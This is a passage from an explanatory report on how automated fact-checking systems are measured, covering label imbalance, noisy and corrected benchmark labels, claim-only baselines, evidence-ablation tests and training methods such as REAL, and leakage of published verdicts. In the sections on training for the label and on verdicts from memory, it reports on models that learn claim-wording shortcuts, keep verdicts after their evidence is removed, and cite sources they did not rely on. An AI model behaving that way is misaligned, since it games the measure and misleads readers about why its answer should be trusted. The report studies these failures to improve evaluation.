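Researchers can also balance the labels before the test. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) draws 200 PolitiFact claims for each rating except True, which had only 165 in the period covered. A program that always gives the same answer can then score no more than about 0.17. But the accuracy is measured on a set in which Pants on Fire claims are about as common as Half True ones, and few users will ask about such a mix.

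An average score does not show which mistakes a system makes. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) examined five programs that check whether a document supports a claim, using LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that ranks such programs by balanced accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo and a small specialised model, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had nearly the same average, 76.2% and 77.4% respectively. On ExpertQA, one of the benchmark's datasets, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 68% of the supported claims and 53% of the unsupported ones, while the small model's two rates were almost exactly reversed.

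The difference matters to anyone who uses these programs to measure how often a language model makes things up. On another component dataset, two of the five programs had the same balanced accuracy, but one underestimated the room for improvement in the language models' output by 12.3 points and the other overestimated it by 11.2. Godbole and Jia recommend publishing the error rate for each label, which takes no extra work and would solve most of the problems with averages.

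### Near misses

If PolitiFact rates a claim Mostly True, a system that answers True and a system that answers Pants on Fire both get no credit. Accuracy and macro-F1 both treat the ratings as unordered categories. A measure that uses their order needs numbers, for example from 0 for Pants on Fire to 5 for True. The mean absolute error is then the average distance between verdict and label:

mean absolute error = sum of |verdict − label| ÷ number of claims

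A lower score is better, and a perfect system scores 0. A simpler alternative is to count the share of verdicts that fall within one step of the label. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper about training models on graded human preferences, defines both measures and justifies the one-step tolerance on the grounds that neighbouring levels can overlap in people's judgement. This argument applies well to fact-checking, because PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* disagreed mostly around the middle ratings.

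The choice between accuracy and mean absolute error can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system gives the exact rating on 60 claims out of 100 and is one step off on the other 40, while another is exactly right on 70 and three steps off on 30. The second system has higher accuracy (0.70 against 0.60), but the first has lower mean absolute error (0.40 against 0.90), and I would guess that most readers of fact-checks would prefer the first.

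Mean absolute error treats every step between labels as the same size. The step from False to Pants on Fire, which depends on whether a claim is ridiculous, counts as much as the step from Mostly False to Half True. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of truthfulness ratings by crowd workers, acknowledges that labels should be about equally far apart for this arithmetic to be valid, but sometimes treats them as equally spaced anyway. "Not enough evidence" has no place on the scale. The measure also favours hedging. Given the shares of the five labels in the data of Sahitaj and colleagues, always answering Half True gives an error of 1.24 and always answering False gives 1.71, even though False is correct more often.

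### When some of the labels are wrong

All these measures treat the labels as correct. The effect of wrong labels is easiest to work out with two labels, "true" and "false". Let a be the share of claims the system actually gets right, and r the share that are labelled correctly. Assume for now that the system's errors are independent of the label errors, so the system is as likely to fail on a wrongly labelled claim as on any other.

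The verdict can match the label in two ways. Both can be right, which happens on a share ar of the claims. Or both can be wrong, which happens on a share (1−a)(1−r), and because there are only two labels, two wrong answers are always the same answer. Adding the two gives:

measured accuracy = ar + (1−a)(1−r)

With r = 0.90 this simplifies to 0.10 + 0.80a. A perfect system scores 0.90, because it is marked wrong wherever the label is wrong. Systems with true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 score 0.82 and 0.74, so a ten-point lead shrinks to eight. The better system still scores higher, but the difference is harder to detect. If each system had its own random sample of claims, researchers would need about twice as many claims as with error-free labels to establish the lead with the same confidence. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) gives a general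 formula, under the same assumption, for how many imperfectly labelled test examples are needed to match a given number of perfectly labelled ones.

Anyone who knows r can solve the formula for true accuracy. For example, a measured accuracy of 0.80 with r = 0.90 implies a true accuracy of 0.875. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) extends this kind of correction to precision, recall and F-scores, with a margin of uncertainty for each, but the method requires the labellers' error rates. Nobody knows these rates for fact-checkers. How often fact-checkers agree would reveal their error rates only if their errors were independent. Two fact-checkers who were each right 90% of the time would then agree on 82% of claims with two possible labels.

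Independence is also the assumption most likely to fail. A system and a fact-checker may rely on the same misleading source. A system trained on PolitiFact's archive may learn to answer "false" whenever a speaker has offered no proof, as PolitiFact's rules encourage. In the extreme case, a system reproduces every label. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, that system scores 1.00 despite being wrong on a tenth of the claims, ten points higher than a system that is right on all of them.

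A system doesn't have to repeat every wrong label to score higher than a system that is always right. Suppose 90% of the labels are correct, and a system is right on 95% of the correctly labelled claims and repeats 60% of the wrong labels. Its measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.915, although its true accuracy is 0.895. A system that is always right would score 0.90. Unless a system's errors are independent of the label errors, a measured accuracy of 0.90 against these labels is compatible with any true accuracy from 0.80 to 1.00. Most published differences between good systems are smaller than this range.

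Evidence from other fields suggests that label errors can change which model looks best. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gradually removed correctly labelled pictures from image-recognition test sets, so that mislabelled ones made up a growing share. At certain shares, the model that scored higher on the original labels scored lower on the corrected ones.

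### Correcting the labels of fourteen benchmarks

Seo and colleagues took examples from 14 fact-verification benchmarks, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact, in which a system must decide whether a document supports a statement. They first used a language model to screen out statements that can't be checked on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" means. The screening removed about 42% of the examples. They removed a further 3% because the statements repeated the document almost word for word. After balancing the labels and deleting duplicates, they had 1,749 examples.

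Checking all of these examples by hand would have taken too long, so four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) screened them for suspicious labels. Each model gave a verdict and reasons for every example, and at least one contradicted the label in 40% of cases. GPT-4o mini then checked, in three separate roles, whether the reasons covered the whole statement, whether they fitted the verdict, and whether each step was sound. Only the 344 examples that passed all three checks went on to people.

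Two of the paper's authors read all 344 cases, spending about four minutes on each, and answered whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything in it was debatable. If neither found anything debatable, they counted the label as wrong when both judged the reasoning correct, and the model as wrong when both judged it incorrect. They counted the rest as ambiguous, after a second round to catch their mistakes.

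| Outcome | Examples | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

When a model disagreed with the label and gave reasons that passed the screening, it was clearly wrong only a fifth of the time. Many of the ambiguous cases depend on how much a reader may infer. Judging one statement requires knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for the football club Manchester United. In another kind of case, the document gives a figure of 1000.3 and the statement says 1000.

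The researchers corrected the 117 wrong labels, removed the 159 ambiguous examples, and scored nine models before and after. The scores are macro-F1, in points out of 100, for the five models that were at the top beforehand:

| Model | Before | Rank | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
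| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for this task, fell from second place to fifth. With about 1,700 examples, chance alone moves a score by roughly a point, so neither MiniCheck's original 0.7-point lead over o1 nor its half-point gap to fourth place afterwards means much. Its fall from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind is more telling. Independent label errors would have narrowed the gap between the two models without reversing it.

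The ambiguous examples help to explain the reversal. Against the original labels, MiniCheck scored 30.9 on these examples, o1 scored 9.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model than o1, scored 13.5. MiniCheck had evidently gained points on examples whose benchmark labels were open to dispute. The scores are so low partly because an example was included only if at least one strong language model disagreed with its label, which made other strong models likely to disagree with it too.

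The same selection could have biased the corrected ranking. If all four models make the same mistake as a benchmark, nobody inspects the example and the wrong label stays. If they disagree with the label, people read an argument for the opposite verdict before deciding. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking for this reason, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may well make some of the same errors. MiniCheck has a similar tie, since part of its training data came from Llama 3.1 405B. To measure the bias, people who haven't seen any model's reasoning could check a random sample of the other 1,405 examples.

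The researchers warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the examples and inspected only a fifth of them. The figure applies even less to PolitiFact's ratings. Unlike these labels, which record whether a document supports a claim, PolitiFact's ratings depend on a search for evidence and on judgements about omissions.

A model's score also depends partly on its familiarity with the benchmark's conventions. With nine worked examples in the prompt, o1's score on the corrected data rose from 85.4 to 88.7. On ambiguous examples that required outside knowledge, the share it labeled supported fell from 84% to 53%, apparently because the worked examples led it to apply a stricter standard for support.

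### Keeping the disagreement

Removing ambiguous examples makes a test cleaner, but users will still ask about ambiguous claims. Another option is to keep every annotator's answer and use the distribution as the label. If six annotators out of ten say "refuted" and four say "supported", the label is 60% refuted and 40% supported.

Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) built *AmbiFC* on this idea. It contains about 10,000 claims derived from questions people really wanted answered, with annotations of some 50,000 Wikipedia passages. The annotators often disagreed about whether a passage supported a claim, and they disagreed more when the claim left something unspecified or the passage made it only probable. Models trained to predict the distribution of annotators' answers did best. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports a similar result on three datasets of images and text.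 Training on distributions matched or improved accuracy on the usual single labels, and brought the models' probabilities on average 32% closer to the annotators'.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how close the system's probabilities are to the annotators' shares. It is the sum over all labels of p × ln(p ÷ q), where p is the share of annotators who chose the label and q is the probability the system gave it. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. On the claim that split six to four, the divergence is 0 for a system that gives "refuted" a probability of 0.60 and about 1.18 for one that gives it 0.99. Accuracy gives both systems full credit, because "refuted" is the majority answer and both give it the higher probability.

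A majority label also doesn't show how the minority voted. *In Crowd Veritas* compares two sets of ten votes, one with six for False and four for Pants on Fire, the other with six for False and four for True. Both sets produce the label False, although four of the ten voters in the second thought the claim was true.

Disagreement can also come from error rather than ambiguity. In their second round, Seo and colleagues re-examined 106 examples on which two annotators had given opposite answers although neither had noticed anything debatable. In such cases at least one annotator may have misread the document, and a distribution would include the mistake as if it were a legitimate reading. With only two or three annotators per claim, one mistake changes the distribution a great deal.

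La Barbera and colleagues point out that probabilistic verdicts are hard to compare and to match to what users expect. They would prefer systems that rank documents by relevance and reliability to systems that classify claims. Tests built on published fact-checks face a more basic obstacle, because a rating in PolitiFact's archive is a single label even when the three editors split two to one. A researcher who wants a distribution of labels has to pay several people to check the claim again.

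## Whether the verdict depends on the evidence

The measures described so far compare a verdict with a label and ignore how the system reached it. Researchers can test whether the verdict depends on the evidence by changing what the system reads. For a claim-only baseline, they withhold all evidence and count how many verdicts still match the labels. For evidence ablation, they let the system check the claim normally, then remove the evidence it cited and ask again. Of the four imaginary systems that checked the claim about McDonald's fries, the one that judges by tone and the one that relies on memory would answer "false" in both tests. The one that reads the supplier pages would have to answer that it can't tell.

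### Verdicts from the claim alone

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a language model from Google, to label FEVER claims without seeing any evidence. It matched the label on 61.7% of the claims, while always giving the same answer would have matched 33.3%. The leading system that read the evidence was only about eight points more accurate than BERT. Much of BERT's accuracy came from the wording of the claims. FEVER's annotators had often made false claims by negating true sentences, so 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training data, and 90% of those of "yet to", were in refuted claims.

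BERT had also been trained on Wikipedia, which could have given it some of the answers. To see how much such knowledge mattered, the researchers trained a simpler claim-only model twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones.

They then wrote a test set in which the claim alone does not reveal the verdict. For example, FEVER has the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" with a sentence about Aristotle's years at Plato's Academy. They added the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" and an invented sentence to support it. Matching each claim with each sentence gives four pairs in which each claim is supported once and refuted once, so a claim-only model can do no better than 50%. The leading system's accuracy fell from 81.8% on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on this set.

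Claims from real fact-checks contain cues as well. Wang's models for LIAR were given no evidence but did somewhat better than guessing. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) attributes the cues in LIAR and MultiFC to political viewpoints, whereas those in FEVER come from annotators' shortcuts.

In *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2021), Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima withheld the claim instead. They trained BERT on PolitiFact claims, with the top ten Google search snippets as evidence. Its macro-F1 was 0.282 with the claim alone, 0.292 with the claim and snippets, and 0.359 with the snippets alone. A model that sees only the snippets can't verify a claim, because "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could bring up the same ones. The researchers had excluded snippets from the fact-checker's own site, but others may have leaked the verdict. *Missing Counter-Evidence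 Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) found that on Snopes claims without such leaks, a claim-only model beat an evidence-only one.

A third approach keeps the claim and changes a detail in the evidence. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced VitaminC, a dataset built from more than 100,000 Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. One edit raised the figure for worldwide sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 to 5.264 million, so the old sentence refutes the claim that Toyota had sold more than 5 million and the new one supports it. A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict on only 56% of such pairs, compared with 86% after training that included VitaminC. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) draws 5,227 pairs from the VitaminC test data in which only a number in the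 evidence changes the label.

### Nine models on four datasets

Language models have improved since then and know far more. In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues published a comparison of nine models on AVeriTeC, SciFact (expert-written biomedical claims), ClimateCheck (social media posts about the climate) and ClimateFEVER (climate claims checked against Wikipedia). Five never saw evidence: a random guesser, two classifiers that count words, and two small language models, DistilRoBERTa and Longformer, trained on each dataset's claims. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which were not trained on the datasets, judged the claims both with and without search results. The other two were AIC CTU, which won a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, and Sanctuary, the runner-up.

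The first column of figures below shows how far a word-counting classifier exceeded random guessing in macro-F1 when it saw only the claims. The other columns show changes in Llama's accuracy. All figures are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Claim-only gain over chance | Adding retrieved evidence (8B / 70B) | Replacing it with gold evidence (8B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 13.7 | +21.6 / +6.8 | +16 / +14 |
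| SciFact | 6.5 | +0.3 / +0.3 | +19 / +18 |
| ClimateCheck | 26.7 | −24.4 / −19.4 | +14 / +15 |
| ClimateFEVER | 15.0 | +3.9 / +20.1 | +20 / +22 |

Retrieved evidence raised Llama 70B's accuracy on AVeriTeC from 64.0% to 70.8%, but its macro-F1 stayed at about 43. The model's large gain on ClimateFEVER is partly explained by an unusually poor baseline, since without evidence it called more than 85% of the claims refuted, although fewer than 20% were.

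On ClimateCheck, retrieved evidence made both Llama models much worse. The posts use slang and hashtags, the evidence comes from 394,269 scientific abstracts, and keyword search mostly returned irrelevant ones. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that such evidence misleads the models. But they instructed Llama to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was insufficient, and they found that language models overused this verdict on informal and scientific claims. A model that gives this answer after reading an irrelevant abstract has followed its instructions, but label accuracy counts the answer as wrong. Some of the 19-point loss may therefore come from Llama correctly relying on the evidence.

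The researchers called retrieval the main bottleneck because of the gains from gold evidence. Retrieval can't fully explain the results on ClimateCheck, though. Adding 15 points to the 34.5% that Llama 70B scored with retrieved evidence gives roughly 50%, still below the 53.9% it scored with no evidence.

They also gave Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model from Anthropic, 63 AVeriTeC claims with the same prompt each time. Its verdict matched the fact-checkers' label for 51 claims (81.0%) with no evidence, 24 (38.1%) with retrieved evidence and 55 (87.3%) with gold evidence. Letting it search again when it was unsure raised the number of matches with retrieved evidence from 24 to 30. On 55 ClimateCheck claims, it matched 38 labels with no evidence, 33 with retrieved evidence and 39 with gold evidence.

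The difference between 24 and 55 must come from the evidence, because everything else stayed the same. A researcher who tested Claude only with gold evidence would see 87% and might credit it to careful reading, even though the model reaches 81% with no evidence. Whether it knew the facts or remembered published verdicts is a separate question. It is also unclear why retrieved evidence hurt its performance so much. Claude may have answered "not enough evidence" whenever the search results fell short, which could be checked in its individual verdicts.

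The ranking of the systems depends on the dataset and the metric. Each cell gives accuracy and then macro-F1, both in percent:

| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, claim only | 55.2 / 37.1 | 42.7 / 39.6 | 60.2 / 59.5 | 39.6 / 36.8 |
| Longformer, claim only | 57.5 / 37.8 | 46.1 / 43.8 | 61.8 / 60.7 | 44.1 / 29.3 |
| Llama 70B, claim only | 64.0 / 43.4 | 47.0 / 39.3 | 53.9 / 44.8 | 24.0 / 17.5 |
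| Llama 70B, retrieved evidence | 70.8 / 43.2 | 47.3 / 44.9 | 34.5 / 32.0 | 44.2 / 34.7 |
| Sanctuary | 70.9 / 48.2 | 70.2 / 70.0 | 37.0 / 31.5 | 44.6 / 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | 60.6 / 37.1 | 56.6 / 48.2 | 39.7 / 28.7 | 45.2 / 33.6 |

Sanctuary is far ahead on SciFact but more than 20 points behind a word counter on ClimateCheck. On AVeriTeC, it beats AIC CTU in both accuracy and macro-F1, but AIC CTU won the competition, whose score also took evidence into account. On the two climate datasets, AIC CTU has higher accuracy but lower macro-F1 than Sanctuary.

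Small differences in the table mean little. Two Claude models reviewed 40 of the errors, and both judged 38% of them to be labelling mistakes or debatable cases. The kappa between the models was only 0.55, and no person repeated the review, but it is still sensible of Usmanova and colleagues to treat gaps under about five points as noise. The differences on ClimateCheck are much larger.

### Removing the evidence a system cites

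A claim-only baseline shows what a system could do without evidence, but not whether it uses evidence when it has some. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a test for this. The model receives a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this for four rounds.

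In one example, Llama 3 8B labelled the claim "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" as "supported" and cited the sentence that states this. When that sentence was removed, the model still chose "supported" and cited a different sentence, which doesn't support the claim. If the remaining text contains no support, a model that relies only on the text should switch to "not enough evidence".

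Let a₀ be the share of verdicts that match the label at the start, and aᵣ the share that still match after r rounds of deletion. The label stays the same throughout, so a model that correctly switches to "not enough evidence" lowers aᵣ. The researchers calculate three scores:

Immediate Sensitivity = 1 − a₁ ÷ a₀

End-State Retention = 1 − a₄ ÷ a₀

Ideal Offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) ÷ 4

For all three, a higher score means that the verdict depends more on the evidence. The name "End-State Retention" is confusing because the score rises as fewer verdicts are retained.

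Suppose a model matches 90% of the labels initially, and 45%, 27%, 18% and 18% in the four rounds that follow. Half of its initial matches are gone after the first round, so its Immediate Sensitivity is 0.50. A fifth remain after the last round, so its End-State Retention is 0.80. The average over the four rounds is 27%, so its Ideal Offset is 0.73. Unlike Immediate Sensitivity, the Ideal Offset isn't divided by the initial match rate, a₀, so a model can also score well on it by being wrong from the start.

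The table gives the results on FEVER, with the scores multiplied by 100. The last column is a₁, worked out from the accuracy and the Immediate Sensitivity.

| Model | Accuracy | Immediate Sensitivity | End-State Retention | Ideal Offset | Still matching after first removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 | 20% |
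| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ablated evidence | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 1% |

None of these models is among today's best. Of the four without extra training, GPT-4o mini had the highest accuracy and Gemini the lowest, but Gemini's verdicts depended most on the cited evidence. Accuracy could also fall because a model switched from "supported" to "refuted", which would be guessing. The researchers counted these switches and found at most 3% for any model on any dataset.

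### Training for the label

The last two rows of the table show that training a model for label accuracy can make its verdicts less dependent on the evidence. Deng and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER claims with their documents, correct labels and gold evidence. Its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 96.2%, but its Immediate Sensitivity fell from 43.8 to 10.8, so about 86% of its verdicts still matched the label after the cited evidence was removed, compared with 47% before training.

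A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose this version over every other model in the table. Asking for evidence as well would not have helped, because the fine-tuned model gave the right label and cited at least one gold sentence on 93.9% of the claims. It could still give the same verdict without the gold sentence.

The alternative method, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), shows the model each claim twice. The first version has the full list of sentences S, and the correct response is the true label l* with its gold evidence E*. The second has the list with the gold evidence deleted, and the correct response is "not enough evidence" with no citation. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

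loss = −log P(l*, E* | claim, S) − log P(not enough evidence, no citation | claim, S without E*)

Each penalty is large when the model gives the correct response a low probability. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the first penalty, so it never penalises the model for keeping a verdict when the evidence is missing. The model trained with both penalties scored 95.7% accuracy on FEVER and 99.1 on Immediate Sensitivity. Accuracy differs by only half a point between the two fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show how differently they behave.

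The models had trained only on FEVER, and the researchers also tested them on three other datasets. Each cell gives accuracy and then Immediate Sensitivity:

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | REAL |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.2 / 10.8 | 95.7 / 99.1 |
| SciFact | 90.0 / 9.8 | 89.4 / 92.2 |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.5 / 3.9 | 74.9 / 95.6 |
| Check-COVID | 87.9 / 9.2 | 88.9 / 92.6 |

REAL lowered accuracy by almost ten points on Climate-FEVER, where the evidence consists of isolated sentences from different articles. The test excluded all claims labelled "not enough evidence", so a model could never gain accuracy by giving that answer. Some of the drop may come from claims that really could not be decided from those sentences.

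Reinforcement learning can create the same problem more directly, because the model tries many ways of checking a claim and learns from whichever earns a reward. *OpenFC* (2026) points out that if the reward is for the label alone, two attempts that reach the same verdict earn the same credit, however differently they gathered evidence. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) were concerned about models that check one part of a compound claim and then answer "supported". In their system, a correct "supported" or "refuted" verdict earns two points if the model has found all the gold evidence, one point if it has found more than half, and nothing otherwise, for example if it has found one of three gold sentences. A separate reward of up to one point depends on how closely the chosen evidence overlaps with the gold evidence.

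Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, measured what happens without such rewards. They trained four small Qwen models to write questions, search for answers and give a verdict on AVeriTeC claims. They rewarded one version of each model for the right label and for questions and answers similar to the annotators', and another for the right label alone. The label-only version's accuracy was 3.6 to 7.4 points lower, depending on the model. Its AVeriTeC score, which counts a verdict only if the evidence is also good enough, was 7.2 to 17.0 points lower. Part of the gap in AVeriTeC score was to be expected, because the score and the extra rewards use the same measure of text similarity. The gap in accuracy is more surprising, because the label-only version was trained only to get the label right. It probably did worse because this training gave so little information about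 which of the model's steps had helped.

### Whether the verdicts came from memory

Deng and colleagues attribute the unchanged verdicts to parametric knowledge. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the verdicts don't change.

The ordinary fine-tuning data contained no examples labelled "not enough evidence". A model trained on thousands of examples labelled only "supported" or "refuted" may stop using the third label. It would then have to choose between those two labels when the evidence was removed, regardless of what it had learned. REAL's training data included the third label, so the comparison between the two methods mixes the effect of removing evidence with the effect of training on that label. Fine-tuning on FEVER's "not enough info" claims would have made the comparison fairer.

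Forgetting an answer doesn't explain why the model so often picked the right one of the remaining two, but cue words in the claims could. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, a model that saw only the claims matched 79.1% of FEVER's supported and refuted labels. The model and test data were different, but the figure is close enough to 86% to suggest that the fine-tuned Llama had learned many of the same cues. If so, it would have relied on neither the evidence nor knowledge of the subject.

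The test deletes only the evidence the model cites, so other valid evidence may also have remained in the text. The fine-tuned model cited 85% of the gold sentences on FEVER but only 43% on SciFact, so more than half of the gold evidence there could remain after the first round. Later rounds remove nothing if the model cites sentence numbers that don't exist, which sometimes happened. The researchers also trained a version on fuller evidence lists, compiled with the help of three language models, again without removing any evidence. It cited 75% of SciFact's gold sentences, but its Immediate Sensitivity was still only 14.4, so leftover evidence seems to be a small part of the explanation.

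The researchers also looked at the models' internal activity. As they removed sentences from the evidence, the original Llama's activity shifted towards its pattern when answering with no evidence. Some shift is expected, since a prompt with less evidence resembles a prompt with none. The shift was smaller after REAL training, clearly so on FEVER and Check-COVID, but on Climate-FEVER the margins of error overlapped.

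Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, used a method that doesn't depend on what the system cites. They gave a model the same claim up to 500 times, each time with a different selection of the evidence, and estimated how much each piece moved the verdict. Whatever the pieces can't explain goes into a remainder, which includes the effect of the claim's wording and the model's default answer:

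prediction ≈ sum of the contributions of the evidence pieces + remainder

On AVeriTeC, the remainder dominated for both small models the researchers had fine-tuned. AVeriTeC's training data did include claims labelled "not enough evidence", though few of them, so a missing label can't be the only reason fine-tuned models neglect evidence. On FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER, one of the two models relied on evidence to refute claims but seemed to call a claim supported when it found nothing against it. Llama 3.1 70B, without fine-tuning, used the evidence more, although its estimates rest on only 100 selections. Bussotti and colleagues add that a language model can be good at naming the useful evidence without having based its verdict on it.

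REAL's score of 99.1 also calls for some caution, because its training deletes evidence and rewards the answer "not enough evidence", which is nearly what Immediate Sensitivity tests. A model could score well by checking whether a relevant sentence is present and then answering from memory, without reading what the sentence says. Ablation can't detect this, but pairs like the two versions of the Prius sentence can, because both versions are relevant and only their content differs.

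### When a verdict should follow the evidence

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the evidence contradicts what it learned in training. VitaminC includes invented evidence as well as real edits. If an invented sentence implies that no president ever honoured the actor Tom Hanks, the correct verdict in VitaminC on the claim "a president honoured Tom Hanks" is "refuted". Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, count following false evidence in this way as a failure. They want a model to keep a correct verdict when given false evidence and to abandon a wrong one when given accurate evidence.

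They first asked seven models to judge claims from Snopes, PolitiFact and QuanTemp, a dataset of claims with numbers, without any evidence. Where a model was right, they showed it evidence that GPT-4o had altered to be false. Where it was wrong, they showed it the gold evidence. The persistence rate is the share of right verdicts that survive false evidence, the correction rate is the share of wrong verdicts that accurate evidence corrects, and the margin combines them:

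margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

A positive margin means that accurate evidence corrects the model more often than false evidence misleads it. The researchers calculated it separately for verdicts that a model repeated every time they asked and for those it didn't, and added the two. Here are four of the seven models:

| Model | Right without evidence | Right without evidence and after false evidence | Consistent errors that gold evidence corrected | Combined margin |
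|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 44.7% | 29.8% | −0.115 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 45.1% | 40.8% | +0.235 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.5% | 25.3% | 24.7% | −0.521 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.3% | 18.8% | 30.8% | −0.661 |

Without evidence, Qwen scored much higher than DeepSeek. After seeing false evidence, they scored almost the same, which Sun and colleagues describe as a reversal. DeepSeek's higher correction rate is a stronger point in its favour, though DeepSeek still kept most of its consistent errors when shown accurate evidence.

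In a second test, the models judged claims about events after their training. Llama 3 8B corrected 94.8% of its consistent errors on these claims. The claims were all true and came with supporting evidence, so a model that accepts whatever evidence it is given would do very well. The first test suggests that Llama is such a model.

The right behaviour depends on what the user has asked. In tests like those in LLM-AggreFact, the verdict should follow the given document, even if the document is wrong. When a user asks whether a rumour is true, the system should weigh the evidence against what it knows, and it should not discard either because of one bad search result.

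A model's own knowledge can be enough to check well-known facts that don't change. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 without search to Phi-4-mini, a much smaller Microsoft model, with search. On a scale where 100 means perfectly separating true claims from false ones, GPT-4.1 scored 99.5 on a dataset of simple claims about cities, and the small model scored 95.0. GPT-4.1 also scored higher on AVeriTeC, by 76.7 to 72.0. On X-Fact, which has claims in many languages, the small model with search scored higher, by 73.0 to 62.8. Evidence also helps the same model more on some datasets than on others. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), gold evidence added up to 20 points of accuracy on FEVEROUS and much less on HOVER, a dataset whose claims require combining several Wikipedia articles.

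A model can't rely only on stored knowledge to verify claims, because facts can change. The claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon was true until she won it in July 2019. Schuster and colleagues used it as an example of a verdict that should change as soon as the Wikipedia page does. A model that ignored the page would have kept giving the old verdict, and its accuracy on older claims would not have revealed the problem.

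Readers also need evidence to check a verdict. If a system answers from memory and attaches a source it didn't use, the reader may trust the answer for the wrong reason, even when it is correct. For the claim about Queen, once the key sentence is removed from the evidence, the most useful response might be that the text doesn't settle the question but the band did form in London. A test that accepts only one label would count one of those two statements as wrong.

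## Correct verdicts taken from memory, published fact-checks or later evidence

When Usmanova and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of AVeriTeC claims without evidence, its verdicts matched 81% of the labels. AVeriTeC came out in 2023, so the model's training data probably included many of these stories and some of the fact-checks.

By the time researchers test a system on old claims, the answers are available in places where they weren't when the claims first circulated. The system may answer from memory because its training data covered the outcome. It may find the published fact-check through a search. Or it may rely on later evidence, such as a news report about an investigation that began only after the claim. The verdict can be correct in each case, but the score will overstate how well the system would handle a new claim, for which none of this information exists yet. Researchers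 call such information "leakage".

### Published verdicts among the evidence

MultiFC includes Google search results for each claim. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych counted how often those results revealed the verdict. They searched the results for 16,244 claims labelled as misinformation, looking for the addresses of fact-checking sites and for phrases that indicate a verdict. One claim was about a woman found on a desert island through Google Earth, and its results included a page from the site Truth or Fiction that called the story a hoax. Another claim was that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group, and its results included a Pinterest page with the words "fake news reports".

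The search flagged 69.7% of the claims as having leaked evidence. The researchers checked samples by hand and found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones, so the true share is probably about 77%.

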